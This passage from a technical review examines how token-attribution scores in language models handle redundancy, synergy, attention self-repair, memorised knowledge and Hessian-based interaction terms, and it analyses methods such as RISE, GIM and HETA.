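Williams and Beer derive the same difference with the opposite sign, under the older name "interaction information", and point out that redundancy and synergy can cancel. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, describe synergy with two letters, one containing an encrypted message and the other explaining how to decrypt it. Suppose the message is a date and both letters also name a city in plain text, with two equally likely dates and two equally likely cities. Losing just one letter loses the date (1 bit), and losing both loses the date and the city (2 bits). The interaction is $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, even though the letters share one bit and supply another only in combination. An interaction of zero therefore doesn't prove that two tokens act independently.

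With three sources, the sign of the interaction information no longer distinguishes redundancy from synergy. Williams and Beer show that it is +1 bit both for three copies of a bit, which are purely redundant, and for a three-way parity, which is purely synergistic. The number of possible parts in a full decomposition also grows quickly, to more than $5 \times 10^{22}$ for eight sources and a target, so the decomposition is infeasible for the tokens of an ordinary prompt.

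Researchers also disagree about how to measure redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus, partly because some of the desired properties are incompatible. The approaches differ on the size of each part, but almost all satisfy the addition rules. Those rules are enough to derive the two results above, that redundancy drops out of the expected score and that the average interaction is redundancy minus synergy.

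A more practical limitation is that the average interaction can have the opposite sign from the interaction in a particular prompt. Suppose a prompt reports whether each of two sensors has tripped, and an alarm rings if either has. Each sensor trips half the time, independently of the other. When both have tripped, removing one report changes nothing, but removing both lowers the probability of ringing from 1 to 0.75. The interaction is therefore $+\ln(4/3)$, or +0.288 nats, which is redundancy. When only one has tripped, removing its report has an effect of 0.693 nats, removing the other has none, and removing both has an effect of 0.288, so the interaction is −0.405. When neither has tripped, the interaction is zero. The average over the four equally likely prompts is −0.131 nats, which suggests synergy. Conditional mutual information describes a family of prompts, so explaining a single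 prediction requires the scores for that prompt.

A conditional information of zero is also ambiguous, since it fits both a repeated statement and an irrelevant one. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses the decomposition to separate the two in models' written reasoning. Neither an exact repeat of earlier steps nor an irrelevant step adds conditional information about the answer, but only the repeat has positive redundant information. Two steps that compute $3x$ and $2y$ are synergistic when the answer is $3x + 2y$. The paper's repetition index is a step's redundant information minus a multiple of its unique or synergistic information, whichever is larger. On a dataset with labelled repetitions, the index was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than baselines that used information gain or embedding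 similarity. Halder and colleagues estimate these quantities from embeddings of the steps, without removing any text, but their result supports measuring redundancy separately instead of inferring it from a low score.

### How transformers produce joint effects

Attention produces redundancy directly. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the positions' value vectors. The weights sum to one, so removing one position shifts its weight to the others.

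*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls the result attention self-repair. In its example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the first position's score moves all the weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The weight moves to the third position, and the output falls to 0, only when both scores are removed. Deleting one of two mentions of "Oslo", or blocking attention to it, causes the same kind of shift.

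Gradients miss this effect too. Let $a_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the rate at which the output logit $z$ changes with that weight. Edin and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If two positions carry the same information, $g_j - g_k$ is zero. Raising one copy's score takes weight from the other, and the gain and the loss cancel. Any remaining terms involve positions with hardly any weight, so the gradient is close to zero even if $g_j$ is large and the head depends entirely on the two copies.

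To look for self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues took the most influential 1% of attention weights and kept the cases in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of $g$. They found such cases in every input, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the two separate removals. The exact counts mean little because they depend on thresholds that they chose only to get a countable set. The experiment removed attention scores inside the model, not tokens from the prompt, and a token that one head ignores after self-repair may still affect the prediction through other heads.

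Their remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes how backpropagation treats the softmax. It recomputes the weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even. Positions with different information then count in the sum above, and the gradient no longer vanishes. In their tests, the modified gradient matched the effect of a joint removal more closely than the ordinary gradient did. GIM also includes corrections for layer normalization and multiplication.

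On a benchmark for finding the internal connections behind a behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method with results for every task. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the scores, the two methods did about equally well. Edin and colleagues also used GIM to score input tokens on seven models and six datasets, and it beat five other gradient-based methods in most combinations of model and dataset. They left out methods that remove tokens, because of the computation those methods require.

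The softmax correction for self-repair seems to have contributed the least to these token scores. On yes-or-no questions with a two-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 0.59 on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed. Without the softmax correction it scored 0.53, without the layer-normalization correction 0.37, and without the multiplication correction 0.09. With some models, leaving out the softmax correction slightly improved the result. There is therefore stronger evidence that self-repair happens than that correcting for it improves token scores.

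Multiplication naturally produces conjunctions, in which an effect depends on both inputs. An attention score is the product of a query, from the position that is reading, and a key, from the position being read. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the query is 12 and the key is 15, so their product is 180. Setting either to zero removes the whole 180, so the separate effects add up to 360, twice the joint effect. The same double counting occurs with a safe that needs two keys to open, because removing either key keeps it shut.

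Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, tends to reduce the measured effect of a removal. When one component of the vector is removed, the rescaling amplifies the others, which partly compensates for the missing one.

Parity needs a nonlinear step, which the feed-forward layers can provide. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 if Ada and Ben pressed the switch and 0 if they didn't. The expression

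$$\max(0,\, x + y) - 2\max(0,\, x + y - 1)$$

is 0 for no press, 1 for one press and 0 for two. Two units of a feed-forward layer could compute it. A trained model may well solve the lamp prompt differently, for example by tracking the state of the lamp from sentence to sentence, but the joint effect on the output would be the same.

### Copies in documents

Redundancy is common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long documents, where a chart's value may appear again in the text or a summary. In their main sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the region that the benchmark marks as evidence. In a larger sample, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had such a copy. A language model did the annotation, and the two people who checked part of it found that the model missed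 more copies than it wrongly reported.

Yuan and colleagues then took questions with such copies that each model had answered correctly, masked the evidence, and counted how many answers stayed correct.

| Model | Questions | Marked region masked | All known copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
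| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct after the single removal but not after the joint one. This is the same effect as in Mira's case, but in real models, although the samples are small and the test records only whether the answer was correct, not how the probabilities changed. When the fact appeared only in the marked region, masking that region left 11% to 33% of answers correct.

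More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers survived even the joint removal. The annotators may have missed some copies, and the model may have inferred, guessed or already known some answers.

### A copy in the model's weights

When the prompt states a fact that the model also learned in training, the learned fact acts as a second copy that no change to the prompt can remove. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation page stating that the function `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. If the model learned this in training, removing the page hardly changes the answer, so the page gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

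Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on cybersecurity texts to control what the models knew. For the test set, they added six passages to each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts that the models had not seen in fine-tuning. They ranked the passages with four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the before and after rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from the three methods that use the log-probability of the answer generally fell, while scores from the fourth, which uses the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

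Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure support. But a score that measures the effect of removing the passage should change somewhat, because the fine-tuned model depends less on it.

They also tested whether the scores could show which passages came from the fine-tuning texts, reasoning that a relevant passage with a low score must repeat something the model knows. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance, with a best result of 52%. A low score has too many possible causes for this to work: the passage may be irrelevant, another passage may repeat it, or the model may already know its content. The labels are also imperfect, because they record where a passage came from, not whether the model relied on its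 memory of it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether a model's answer comes from memory or from the retrieved passages. They replace a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and ask the question again. They attribute the answer to memory if the model repeats the original fact, and to the passages if it gives the false one. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory.

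Abbas and colleagues then checked how well attribution scores from the original prompt separate the two groups, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores from removing one passage at a time reached only 0.541 to 0.667. Comparing predictions at the disputed token with and without any context gave an average of 0.79. They conclude that even this better signal measures the model's knowledge rather than what it used.

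Their labels have a similar problem. With one model, moving the date by 2 to 5 years gave a memory rate of 4.6%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%, so which source the model follows depends on how plausible the false date is. The test measures which source the model follows when the two conflict, but in ordinary use they usually agree, and both may contribute to the answer.

### What score a duplicate should get

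Researchers disagree about whether a score of zero for a repeated fact is an error. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) defend the zero score in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. Their method, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), scores each unit of context, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage, by its conditional mutual information with the output, then divides each score by the total so that the scores sum to one. RISE counts only the output's unique reliance on each unit, so a repeated unit should get no credit for the repetition.

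Crediting every copy of a repeated passage could make it look as if several independent sources agreed when someone had merely pasted the same text twice. It could also let an attacker make a malicious instruction look more important by repeating it.

In an example from Sengupta and colleagues, person A tells a traveller to turn left at the second block, B repeats the advice, and C gives different directions. The traveller turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want the explanation to give A most of the credit and B almost none. But nothing in their formula favours the first speaker. A's and B's advice can each be recovered equally well from the other, and the paper proves that exact duplicates both get zero.

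The same problem undermines another of their results, that adding a redundant unit does not change the original units' scores. If Mira's prompt contains only the ticket sentence, that sentence has a positive score, but adding the hotel sentence reduces the score to zero. The claim contradicts their result on duplicates, which is correct.

Dividing each score by the total can make the attribution more misleading. Suppose that removing "Mira lives in Bergen" changes the prediction by only 0.01 nats, and that removing any other sentence alone, including either of the two Oslo sentences, changes nothing. The Bergen sentence then gets $0.01/0.01$, or 100%, of the credit for the answer "Oslo".

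The experiments give little reason to prefer RISE to ordinary removal. In a test with 30 examples on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, RISE and removing one unit at a time had the same averages and standard deviations on both measures. This is unsurprising, since the RISE score, before the division, is an expected single-removal KL score. Another test measured how far scores split between duplicates, where lower is better. RISE scored 0.50, ordinary removal 0.73 and attention weights 0.29.

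Whether zero is the right score for each copy of a repeated sentence depends on what the attribution is for. Zero is correct for the effect of removing one copy, which is what an editor needs to know when deciding whether that copy can safely be cut. It is less suitable for security, because an attacker who inserts an instruction twice can bring both copies' scores down to zero and hide them from anyone who looks only at high scores.

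If the goal is to divide the total effect between the copies, scoring both at zero is wrong, because the scores then account for none of the 1.758 nats. Shapley values give each copy half. This also addresses the worry about inflation, because adding exact copies shrinks each share and leaves the total for the fact unchanged.

Yuan and colleagues point out that if two regions state the same fact, masking one, the other or both can't reveal which one the model used. The fact did decide the answer, as the objection holds, but this doesn't show that the model used both sentences. Giving sentence A all the credit and sentence B none would need evidence from inside the model.

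Scoring the fact as a whole instead of scoring each copy resolves much of the dispute. Removing the ticket and the hotel booking together gives 1.758 nats, and adding a third copy to the group doesn't change that score. Sengupta and colleagues include such a group score in their appendix, but computing it requires knowing which pieces of text belong together.

Another option is to report more than one number for each input. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) does this for regression models, which predict a quantity from a set of variables. It splits each variable's importance into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, and identifies which other variables are responsible for the redundant and synergistic parts. For Mira's ticket, a breakdown like this would show no unique contribution and a large redundant one, shared with the hotel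 booking. The result depends on the type of regression model, so the paper suggests repeating the analysis with several types.

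## Where the error comes from in the mathematics

Single removals miss the off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian. To see why, let $g(X)$ be the log-probability of the target token as a function of the context tokens' embeddings, $X$. Suppose that removing token $i$ replaces its embedding with a fixed vector, such as zeros, and let $\Delta x_i$ be the original embedding minus the replacement. (Deleting a token outright shortens the input, so it isn't a step in the space of embeddings and the derivation doesn't cover it.) For a set $R$ of removed tokens, a Taylor expansion around the full context gives

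$$g(X_{\setminus R}) = g(X) - \sum_{i \in R} \nabla_i g^\top \Delta x_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in R} \Delta x_i^\top \sum_{j \in R} H_{ij}\, \Delta x_j + \text{cubic terms},$$

where $X_{\setminus R}$ is the prompt without those tokens and $H_{ij}$ is the block of the Hessian that relates token $i$ to token $j$.

### Diagonal and off-diagonal blocks

The joint log-probability drop is $g(X) - g(X_{\setminus R})$. When $R$ contains only token $i$, the expansion leaves one gradient term and one diagonal block:

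$$g(X) - g(X_{\setminus i}) = \nabla_i g^\top \Delta x_i - \frac{1}{2} \Delta x_i^\top H_{ii}\, \Delta x_i + \text{cubic terms}.$$

Subtracting all the single drops from the joint drop cancels the gradient and every diagonal block. What remains is the interaction:

$$\big[g(X) - g(X_{\setminus R})\big] - \sum_{i \in R} \big[g(X) - g(X_{\setminus i})\big] = -\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} \Delta x_i^\top H_{ij}\, \Delta x_j + \text{cubic terms}.$$

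For two tokens, the blocks $H_{12}$ and $H_{21}$ contribute equally, so the interaction is approximately $-\Delta x_1^\top H_{12}\, \Delta x_2$.

The same cancellation happens at every order of the expansion. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) prove in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that removing one input captures its first-order term and all the higher-order terms that involve that input alone. Removing a patch of inputs also captures the mixed terms among the members of the patch. It still misses the mixed terms between the patch and the rest of the input, so removing whole sentences captures interactions within each sentence but not between them.

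*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that the effect of removing a single input includes, in full, every interaction involving that input. This seems to contradict the earlier analysis because the paper's expansion starts from an input with everything removed rather than from the full input.

A small example (worked here) reconciles the two. Take $f(x, y) = xy$ with both inputs at 1, and let removal set an input to 0. Each single removal lowers $f$ by 1, and so does removing both, which makes the interaction $1 - 2 = -1$. If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts taken away from the full input, then

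$$f = 1 - a - b + ab.$$

The single removals capture $-a$ and $-b$ but miss $ab$. Expanded from the empty input, the whole function is one mixed term, $xy$. The effect of each single removal includes all of this term, so the sum of the effects counts it twice. One can therefore describe the same error as a missing term or as double counting.

### A bound for KL scores

In an appendix on HETA, Pramanik and colleagues use expansions of this kind to analyse the error of simpler scores, which they argue HETA reduces. The lemma in that part of the appendix covers only gradients. A sum of gradient terms omits the entire quadratic part, including the diagonal blocks, so its error is exactly $\frac{1}{2}|\Delta X^\top H(\xi)\, \Delta X|$, where $\Delta X$ collects all the embedding changes and $\xi$ is some point between the full and the reduced prompt.

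The bound for KL scores appears inside the proof of a later theorem. In the notation used for single-removal KL scores, $s_i$, it is

$$\Big| g(X) - g(X_{\setminus R}) - \sum_{i \in R} s_i \Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} \|H_{\text{off}}\|\, \|\Delta X\|^2 + \sum_{i \in R} \varepsilon_i + O(\|\Delta X\|^3).$$

$H_{\text{off}}$ is the Hessian with its diagonal blocks set to zero, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is an allowance for the difference between a token's KL score and its log-probability drop. Pramanik and colleagues assume that such allowances exist and call this calibration.

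The proof has a gap that doesn't affect the bound. The proof expands around the prompt with $R$ removed, and a term of order $\|\Delta X\|^2$ in one line is missing from the next. This term is of the same order as the error being bounded, so omitting it needs a justification. Calculating it for this report shows that it equals the sum of all the off-diagonal terms, because single drops measured from the full context already contain every mixed term. Restoring it changes the off-diagonal error from $+\frac{1}{2}$ to $-\frac{1}{2}$ of that sum. The absolute value is the same, so the inequality holds.

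The bound therefore combines two errors. The off-diagonal term is the interaction between tokens and would remain even if the scores were log-probability drops. The $\varepsilon_i$ terms come from adding up KL scores to predict something that isn't a KL divergence.

### How close KL is to the log-probability drop

The size of $\varepsilon_i$ has a simple formula when the vocabulary has two words (worked here). Let the target's probability fall from $p$ to $q$, and let $\delta$ be the fall in the target's lead, meaning its logit minus the other word's logit. Writing out both quantities gives

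$$\ln\frac{p}{q} - D_{\mathrm{KL}} = (1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right] = (1 - p)\,\delta.$$

The gap is the probability of the other word multiplied by the fall in the target's lead.

| Target's probability | Fall in lead | Log-probability drop | KL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.475 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 → 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.620 | 0.120 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 → 0.731 | −1.000 | −0.380 | 0.120 | −0.500 |
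| 0.9 → 0.1 | 4.394 | 2.197 | 1.758 | 0.439 |
| 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.703 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 → 0.5 | 4.595 | 0.683 | 0.637 | 0.046 |

The calibration assumption suits confident predictions. At a probability of 0.99, the gap is small in both rows, but it is a small share of the drop only when the removal is large enough to overturn the prediction. The gap is 7% of the drop from 0.99 to 0.5, but 69% of the drop from 0.99 to 0.98. At a probability of 0.5, the KL score is a poor substitute for the drop in every row, and it has the wrong sign when a removal raises the target's probability.

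With a larger vocabulary, each word other than the target contributes its original probability times the fall in the target's lead over it, and the gap is the sum of these contributions. The size of the gap still depends mainly on how much probability the other words have.

Small gaps add up over many tokens. In an example worked out for this report, 20 tokens each add 0.1 to the target's lead, and the target has a probability of 0.5 with all of them present. Removing all 20 lowers its log-probability by 1.434, but the 20 KL scores sum to only 0.025. Of the missing 1.409, the calibration gap accounts for 1.000 and interaction for 0.409. Replacing the KL scores with log-probability drops would therefore remove most of the error in this example without measuring any pairs of tokens.

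Pramanik and colleagues also use a stronger condition, that a token's KL score never exceeds its log-probability drop, with negative drops counted as zero. This lets them report an upper limit on the HETA score that depends only on the target. They say they verified the condition for their masking methods, but they give no figures. The condition cannot hold for a token whose removal raises the target's probability, because the drop then counts as zero while the KL score is positive. Such tokens are common in prompts with evidence for competing answers. In Mira's prompt, for example, the sentence about her living in Bergen would probably lower the probability of "Oslo".

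### KL for small changes

The first row of the table has the largest relative gap, with a drop about 41 times the KL score. This is because the KL divergence is quadratic for small changes, while the log-probability drop is linear. If a removal changes the logits by a vector $\Delta z$, the expansion in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{-i}) = \frac{1}{2} \Delta z^\top F\, \Delta z + \text{cubic terms}, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(P) - P P^\top,$$

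where $F$ is called the softmax Fisher matrix. The expression $\Delta z^\top F\, \Delta z$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability. The KL score for a small change is therefore half that variance. It is zero if all the logits move by the same amount, which is right, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In the two-word case, the approximation is $\frac{1}{2}p(1-p)\delta^2$. For a target with probability 0.5 whose lead falls by 1, it gives 0.125, close to the true value of 0.120. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* gives the expansion for one direction of the KL divergence, and *An information upper bound for probability sensitivity* (2022) gives the same quadratic form for the other. The order of the divergence's arguments therefore matters only for larger changes.

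Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, extend this approximation from logits to token embeddings. If $J_i$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to token $i$'s embedding, the KL score is approximately

$$s_i \approx \frac{1}{2} \Delta x_i^\top J_i^\top F J_i\, \Delta x_i.$$

$J_i^\top F J_i$ is the exact Hessian of the KL divergence at the full context, even though it contains no second derivatives of the network. Those derivatives drop out because they are multiplied by the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the network's output, which is zero at the full context, where the divergence is at its minimum.

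This has an important consequence for pairs (worked here). Applying the same formula to two tokens at once and subtracting the single scores leaves

$$s_{12} - s_1 - s_2 \approx \Delta x_1^\top J_1^\top F J_2\, \Delta x_2,$$

which is the covariance between the logit changes caused by removing each token. It is positive when the two tokens push the distribution in the same direction and negative when they push in opposite directions. Two tokens can do either without the network combining them in any way. For small changes, then, the KL interaction measures whether two effects are aligned, and says nothing about whether one token changes what the other does.

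### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether two tokens interact can depend on how one measures their effect. In an example worked for this report, two tokens each add 1 to the target's lead over the only other word, and the target's probability is 0.5 when both are present. Removing one token lowers the lead from 0 to −1, and removing both lowers it to −2. The probability falls to 0.269 and then to 0.119.

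| Measure of the effect | One token removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in lead (logits) | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| Log-probability drop | 0.620 | 1.434 | +0.194 |
| Fall in probability | 0.231 | 0.381 | −0.081 |
| KL divergence | 0.120 | 0.434 | +0.194 |

The tokens are exactly independent on the logit scale, but they look partly redundant on the log-probability scale and partly conjunctive on the probability scale. All three results are correct. As the lead falls, each further unit lost lowers the log-probability by more, because the slope rises from $1 - p = 0.5$ towards 1, but lowers the probability by less, because the probability is already closer to zero.

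Logits are the natural scale for studying how a network adds up evidence, but only the differences between them matter, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output. Log-probabilities suit questions about whole answers, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Probabilities are easier to explain to a user. An interaction score is hard to interpret unless its scale is stated, and scores on different scales shouldn't be compared.

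In the earlier examples of redundancy, conjunction and parity, each removal either has no effect or swaps the two probabilities, so the interaction keeps its sign on any scale that rises with the target's probability. A change of scale can reverse the sign only in less extreme cases, which probably make up most of the cases in real prompts.

### The KL interaction as an average over the vocabulary

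The KL interaction equals 0.194 in the table, exactly the same as the log-probability interaction. This follows from a general identity (worked here). Let $\Delta_R(w)$ be the log-probability drop for word $w$ when the tokens in $R$ are missing. As with single removals, the KL score is the average of these drops:

$$s_R = \sum_w P(w)\, \Delta_R(w).$$

The weights $P(w)$ come from the full context, so they are the same for every removal. Subtracting the single scores therefore gives

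$$s_R - \sum_{i \in R} s_i = \sum_w P(w) \Big[ \Delta_R(w) - \sum_{i \in R} \Delta_i(w) \Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the log-probability interaction for word $w$. The KL interaction is therefore the average of these interactions over all words, weighted by each word's original probability. This identity is exact for removals of any size. It doesn't hold for the reverse KL divergence or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose weights change with each removal.

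The KL interaction is an average over possible next tokens, so it can differ from the interaction for the target token. Suppose that the probabilities of "Oslo", "Bergen" and "Paris" are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), that removing either of two sentences alone changes nothing, and that removing both gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The KL interaction is +0.416 nats, so the two sentences are redundant. But the log-probability interaction for the target, "Oslo", is zero, because the sentences only affect the choice between "Bergen" and "Paris". Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in the average.

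The identity also explains why the two values in the table agree. The log-probability of $w$ is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and that logarithm is the same for every word. The interaction in the log-probability is therefore the interaction in the logit minus a term shared by all words. When the logits are additive, the logit interaction is zero, so every word has the same log-probability interaction, and the average over words has that same value.

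If the logits aren't additive, a word's log-probability interaction also reflects how the network combines the two tokens for that word. For small removals, this part cancels in the average over the vocabulary, leaving the covariance found above. A small KL interaction is therefore weak evidence that the network processes two tokens separately. The log-probability interaction for the target, or the interaction in a difference between two logits, is a more direct test.

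### Why removing a whole token may be too large a step

The expansions above are reliable only for sufficiently small steps, and replacing an embedding with zeros is a step as long as the embedding itself. For two tokens, an exact formula (worked here) shows what the second-order approximation leaves out:

$$\text{interaction} = -\int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \Delta x_1^\top H_{12}(a, b)\, \Delta x_2 \; da\, db.$$

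$H_{12}(a,b)$ is the off-diagonal block after removing a fraction $a$ of the first token and a fraction $b$ of the second. The true interaction averages this block over every combination of partial removals. The approximation uses only the block's value at $a = b = 0$, before any of either token is removed.

For the two tokens that each add 1 to the target's lead, the approximation gives an interaction of 0.25, while the true value is 0.194. If each token adds 5 instead, and the target still starts at a probability of 0.5, the approximation gives 6.25 and the true value is 0.680. The curvature of the softmax is greatest at 0.5 and almost disappears as the probability falls, but the approximation assumes that it stays constant.

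The second-order approximation can also miss an interaction completely. Suppose Mira's ticket and hotel sentences are removed gradually, with $a$ and $b$ going from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed), and the probability of "Oslo" is $0.9 - 0.8ab$. Removing either sentence alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.1. The interaction is 2.197 on the log-probability scale, while the second-order approximation gives 0.889. A second model with probability $0.9 - 0.8a^2b^2$ gives the same results for every whole removal, but its Hessian at the full context is zero, so the approximation is also zero.

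Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested second-order approximations inside language models. They replaced the output of one internal component at a time with its value from a different prompt, and compared the true effect with gradient and second-order estimates. They assume that the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the path, which limits the second-order estimate's error for a step $\delta$ to $L\|\delta\|^3/6$. The quadratic term is a good guide only if it is much larger than this error.

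The second-order estimate was more accurate in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was a 410-million-parameter model choosing between two names, where it raised the error from 22% to 47%. These percentages are average errors for the five components with the largest effects, relative to the range of true effects. Zhang and Wang attribute the failure to a step too large for the expansion, and splitting the step into five parts reduced the error to 18%.

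The second-order correction was also inaccurate on factual recall tasks, where Zhang and Wang replaced one word of the prompt with a random token to obtain the new activations. It left errors of 36% to 66% across five models, and splitting the step into five parts left 32% to 64%. With enough parts the estimate should approach the true effect, so either the output changes sharply over a small stretch of the path or the remaining error has another cause. These experiments changed activations inside the model, so the percentages may not apply to changes in token embeddings. But the results give little reason to expect a single Hessian to be accurate when a fact is removed from the prompt.

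Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature doesn't come mainly from the component being changed. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%. Likewise, one can't expect to estimate $H_{12}$ from a single nonlinear step, such as the softmax in one attention head, because it combines the effects of everything between the two tokens and the output.

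Partial removals also cause a problem because the points along the path aren't embeddings of ordinary text. Liu and colleagues followed a path on which all the embeddings shrink to zero together. Near the end, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, regardless of their meaning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to weight the first positions heavily. At intermediate points, the largest gradients often belonged to words such as "and".

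Layer normalization probably makes such paths less regular. In a model that normalizes each vector before the first attention step, halving an embedding leaves the input to that step almost unchanged. Much of the effect of removing a token may therefore occur near the end of the path, where derivatives taken at the full context are a poor guide to it.

Local derivatives can still help rank tokens. Liu and colleagues' Fisher Scope score keeps only the direction in the model's final hidden state that changes the output distribution most. They replaced the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. With a one-billion-parameter model on a test of long-range context, Fisher Scope reached −1.32 on their summary measure, where lower is better, compared with −1.28 for the best established gradient method and −0.26 for random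 removal.

Across six models and two datasets, the best of the three scores significantly beat the better of two established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, and picking the best score from each group after seeing the results favours the group of three. The large margin over random removal is more informative, because it shows that derivatives at the full context can find tokens that matter when they are removed completely. The test doesn't measure whether the scores add up to the joint effect, which also depends on the off-diagonal blocks.

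## HETA: adding curvature and attention flow to the KL score

Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA) combines the single-removal KL score with two other measurements. Pramanik and colleagues, who presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, argue that the combination is more faithful than the KL score alone. The score of context token $i$ is

$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

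The gate $M_i$ measures the attention flow from the token to the position where the model makes its prediction. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability, and $I_i$ is the single-removal KL score, called $s_i$ above. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the main experiments. None of these quantities can be negative, so HETA, like the KL score, doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the target's probability.

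### Computing the three parts

The gate starts from attention rollout, an established technique that follows attention backwards from the target position through the layers, multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths. HETA multiplies the rollout for each head, $\Phi$, by the size of the vector that the head takes from token $i$:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} \Phi^{(l,h)}(i \to T)\, \big\| V_i^{(l,h)} W_O^{(l,h)} \big\|_1.$$

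The sums run over layers and heads, $T$ is the target position, $V_i$ is the token's value vector and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The norm is a sum of absolute values, and dividing by $Z$ makes the gates of all tokens sum to one. The norm matters because a position can have a large attention weight and still contribute almost nothing to the head's output if its value vector is close to zero.

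Pramanik and colleagues call this a causal gate because a token with no attention path to the target gets a gate of zero and therefore a score of zero. But in a standard decoder, the softmax gives every earlier position some weight, so every context token has a path, and the gate scales scores but rarely excludes a token. The gate also follows only attention. An appendix describes it as covering the feed-forward layers too, through the Hessian, but the formula for $M_i$ contains no Hessian. The feed-forward layers affect the score through $S_i$ and $I_i$, which depend on the whole network.

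Multiplying the Hessian by a vector is much easier than writing it out, because the product is just the rate at which the gradient changes in that vector's direction, and computing it costs only a few ordinary passes. HETA uses such products to estimate each token's curvature:

1. Draw a vector $r$ with a random sign, +1 or −1, for each number in token $i$'s embedding and zeros for all other tokens.
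2. Compute the product $Hr$.
3. Keep the part of the result that belongs to token $i$ and add up its absolute values.
4. Repeat with new random signs and average the results.

With $m$ repetitions, this gives

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \big\| H_{ii}\, r_k \big\|_1.$$

Random signs make the entries in a row partly cancel. For example, a row of (3, 4) gives 7, 1, −1 or −7, so the average absolute value is 4. $S_i$ is therefore a rough measure of how large the block is. The random directions are also unrelated to $\Delta x_i$, the direction in which removal moves the embedding.

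The KL term needs one more run of the model for each token, with that token's embedding replaced. For an answer of several tokens, HETA computes the score at each target position and adds up the results.

$S_i$ and $I_i$ have different units. Doubling every embedding and adjusting the first layer to keep the model's outputs the same would leave the KL scores unchanged but reduce the second derivatives to a quarter of their original values. Weighting both terms by 0.5 therefore doesn't give them equal influence, and the balance between them can differ from model to model.

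### A two-token example

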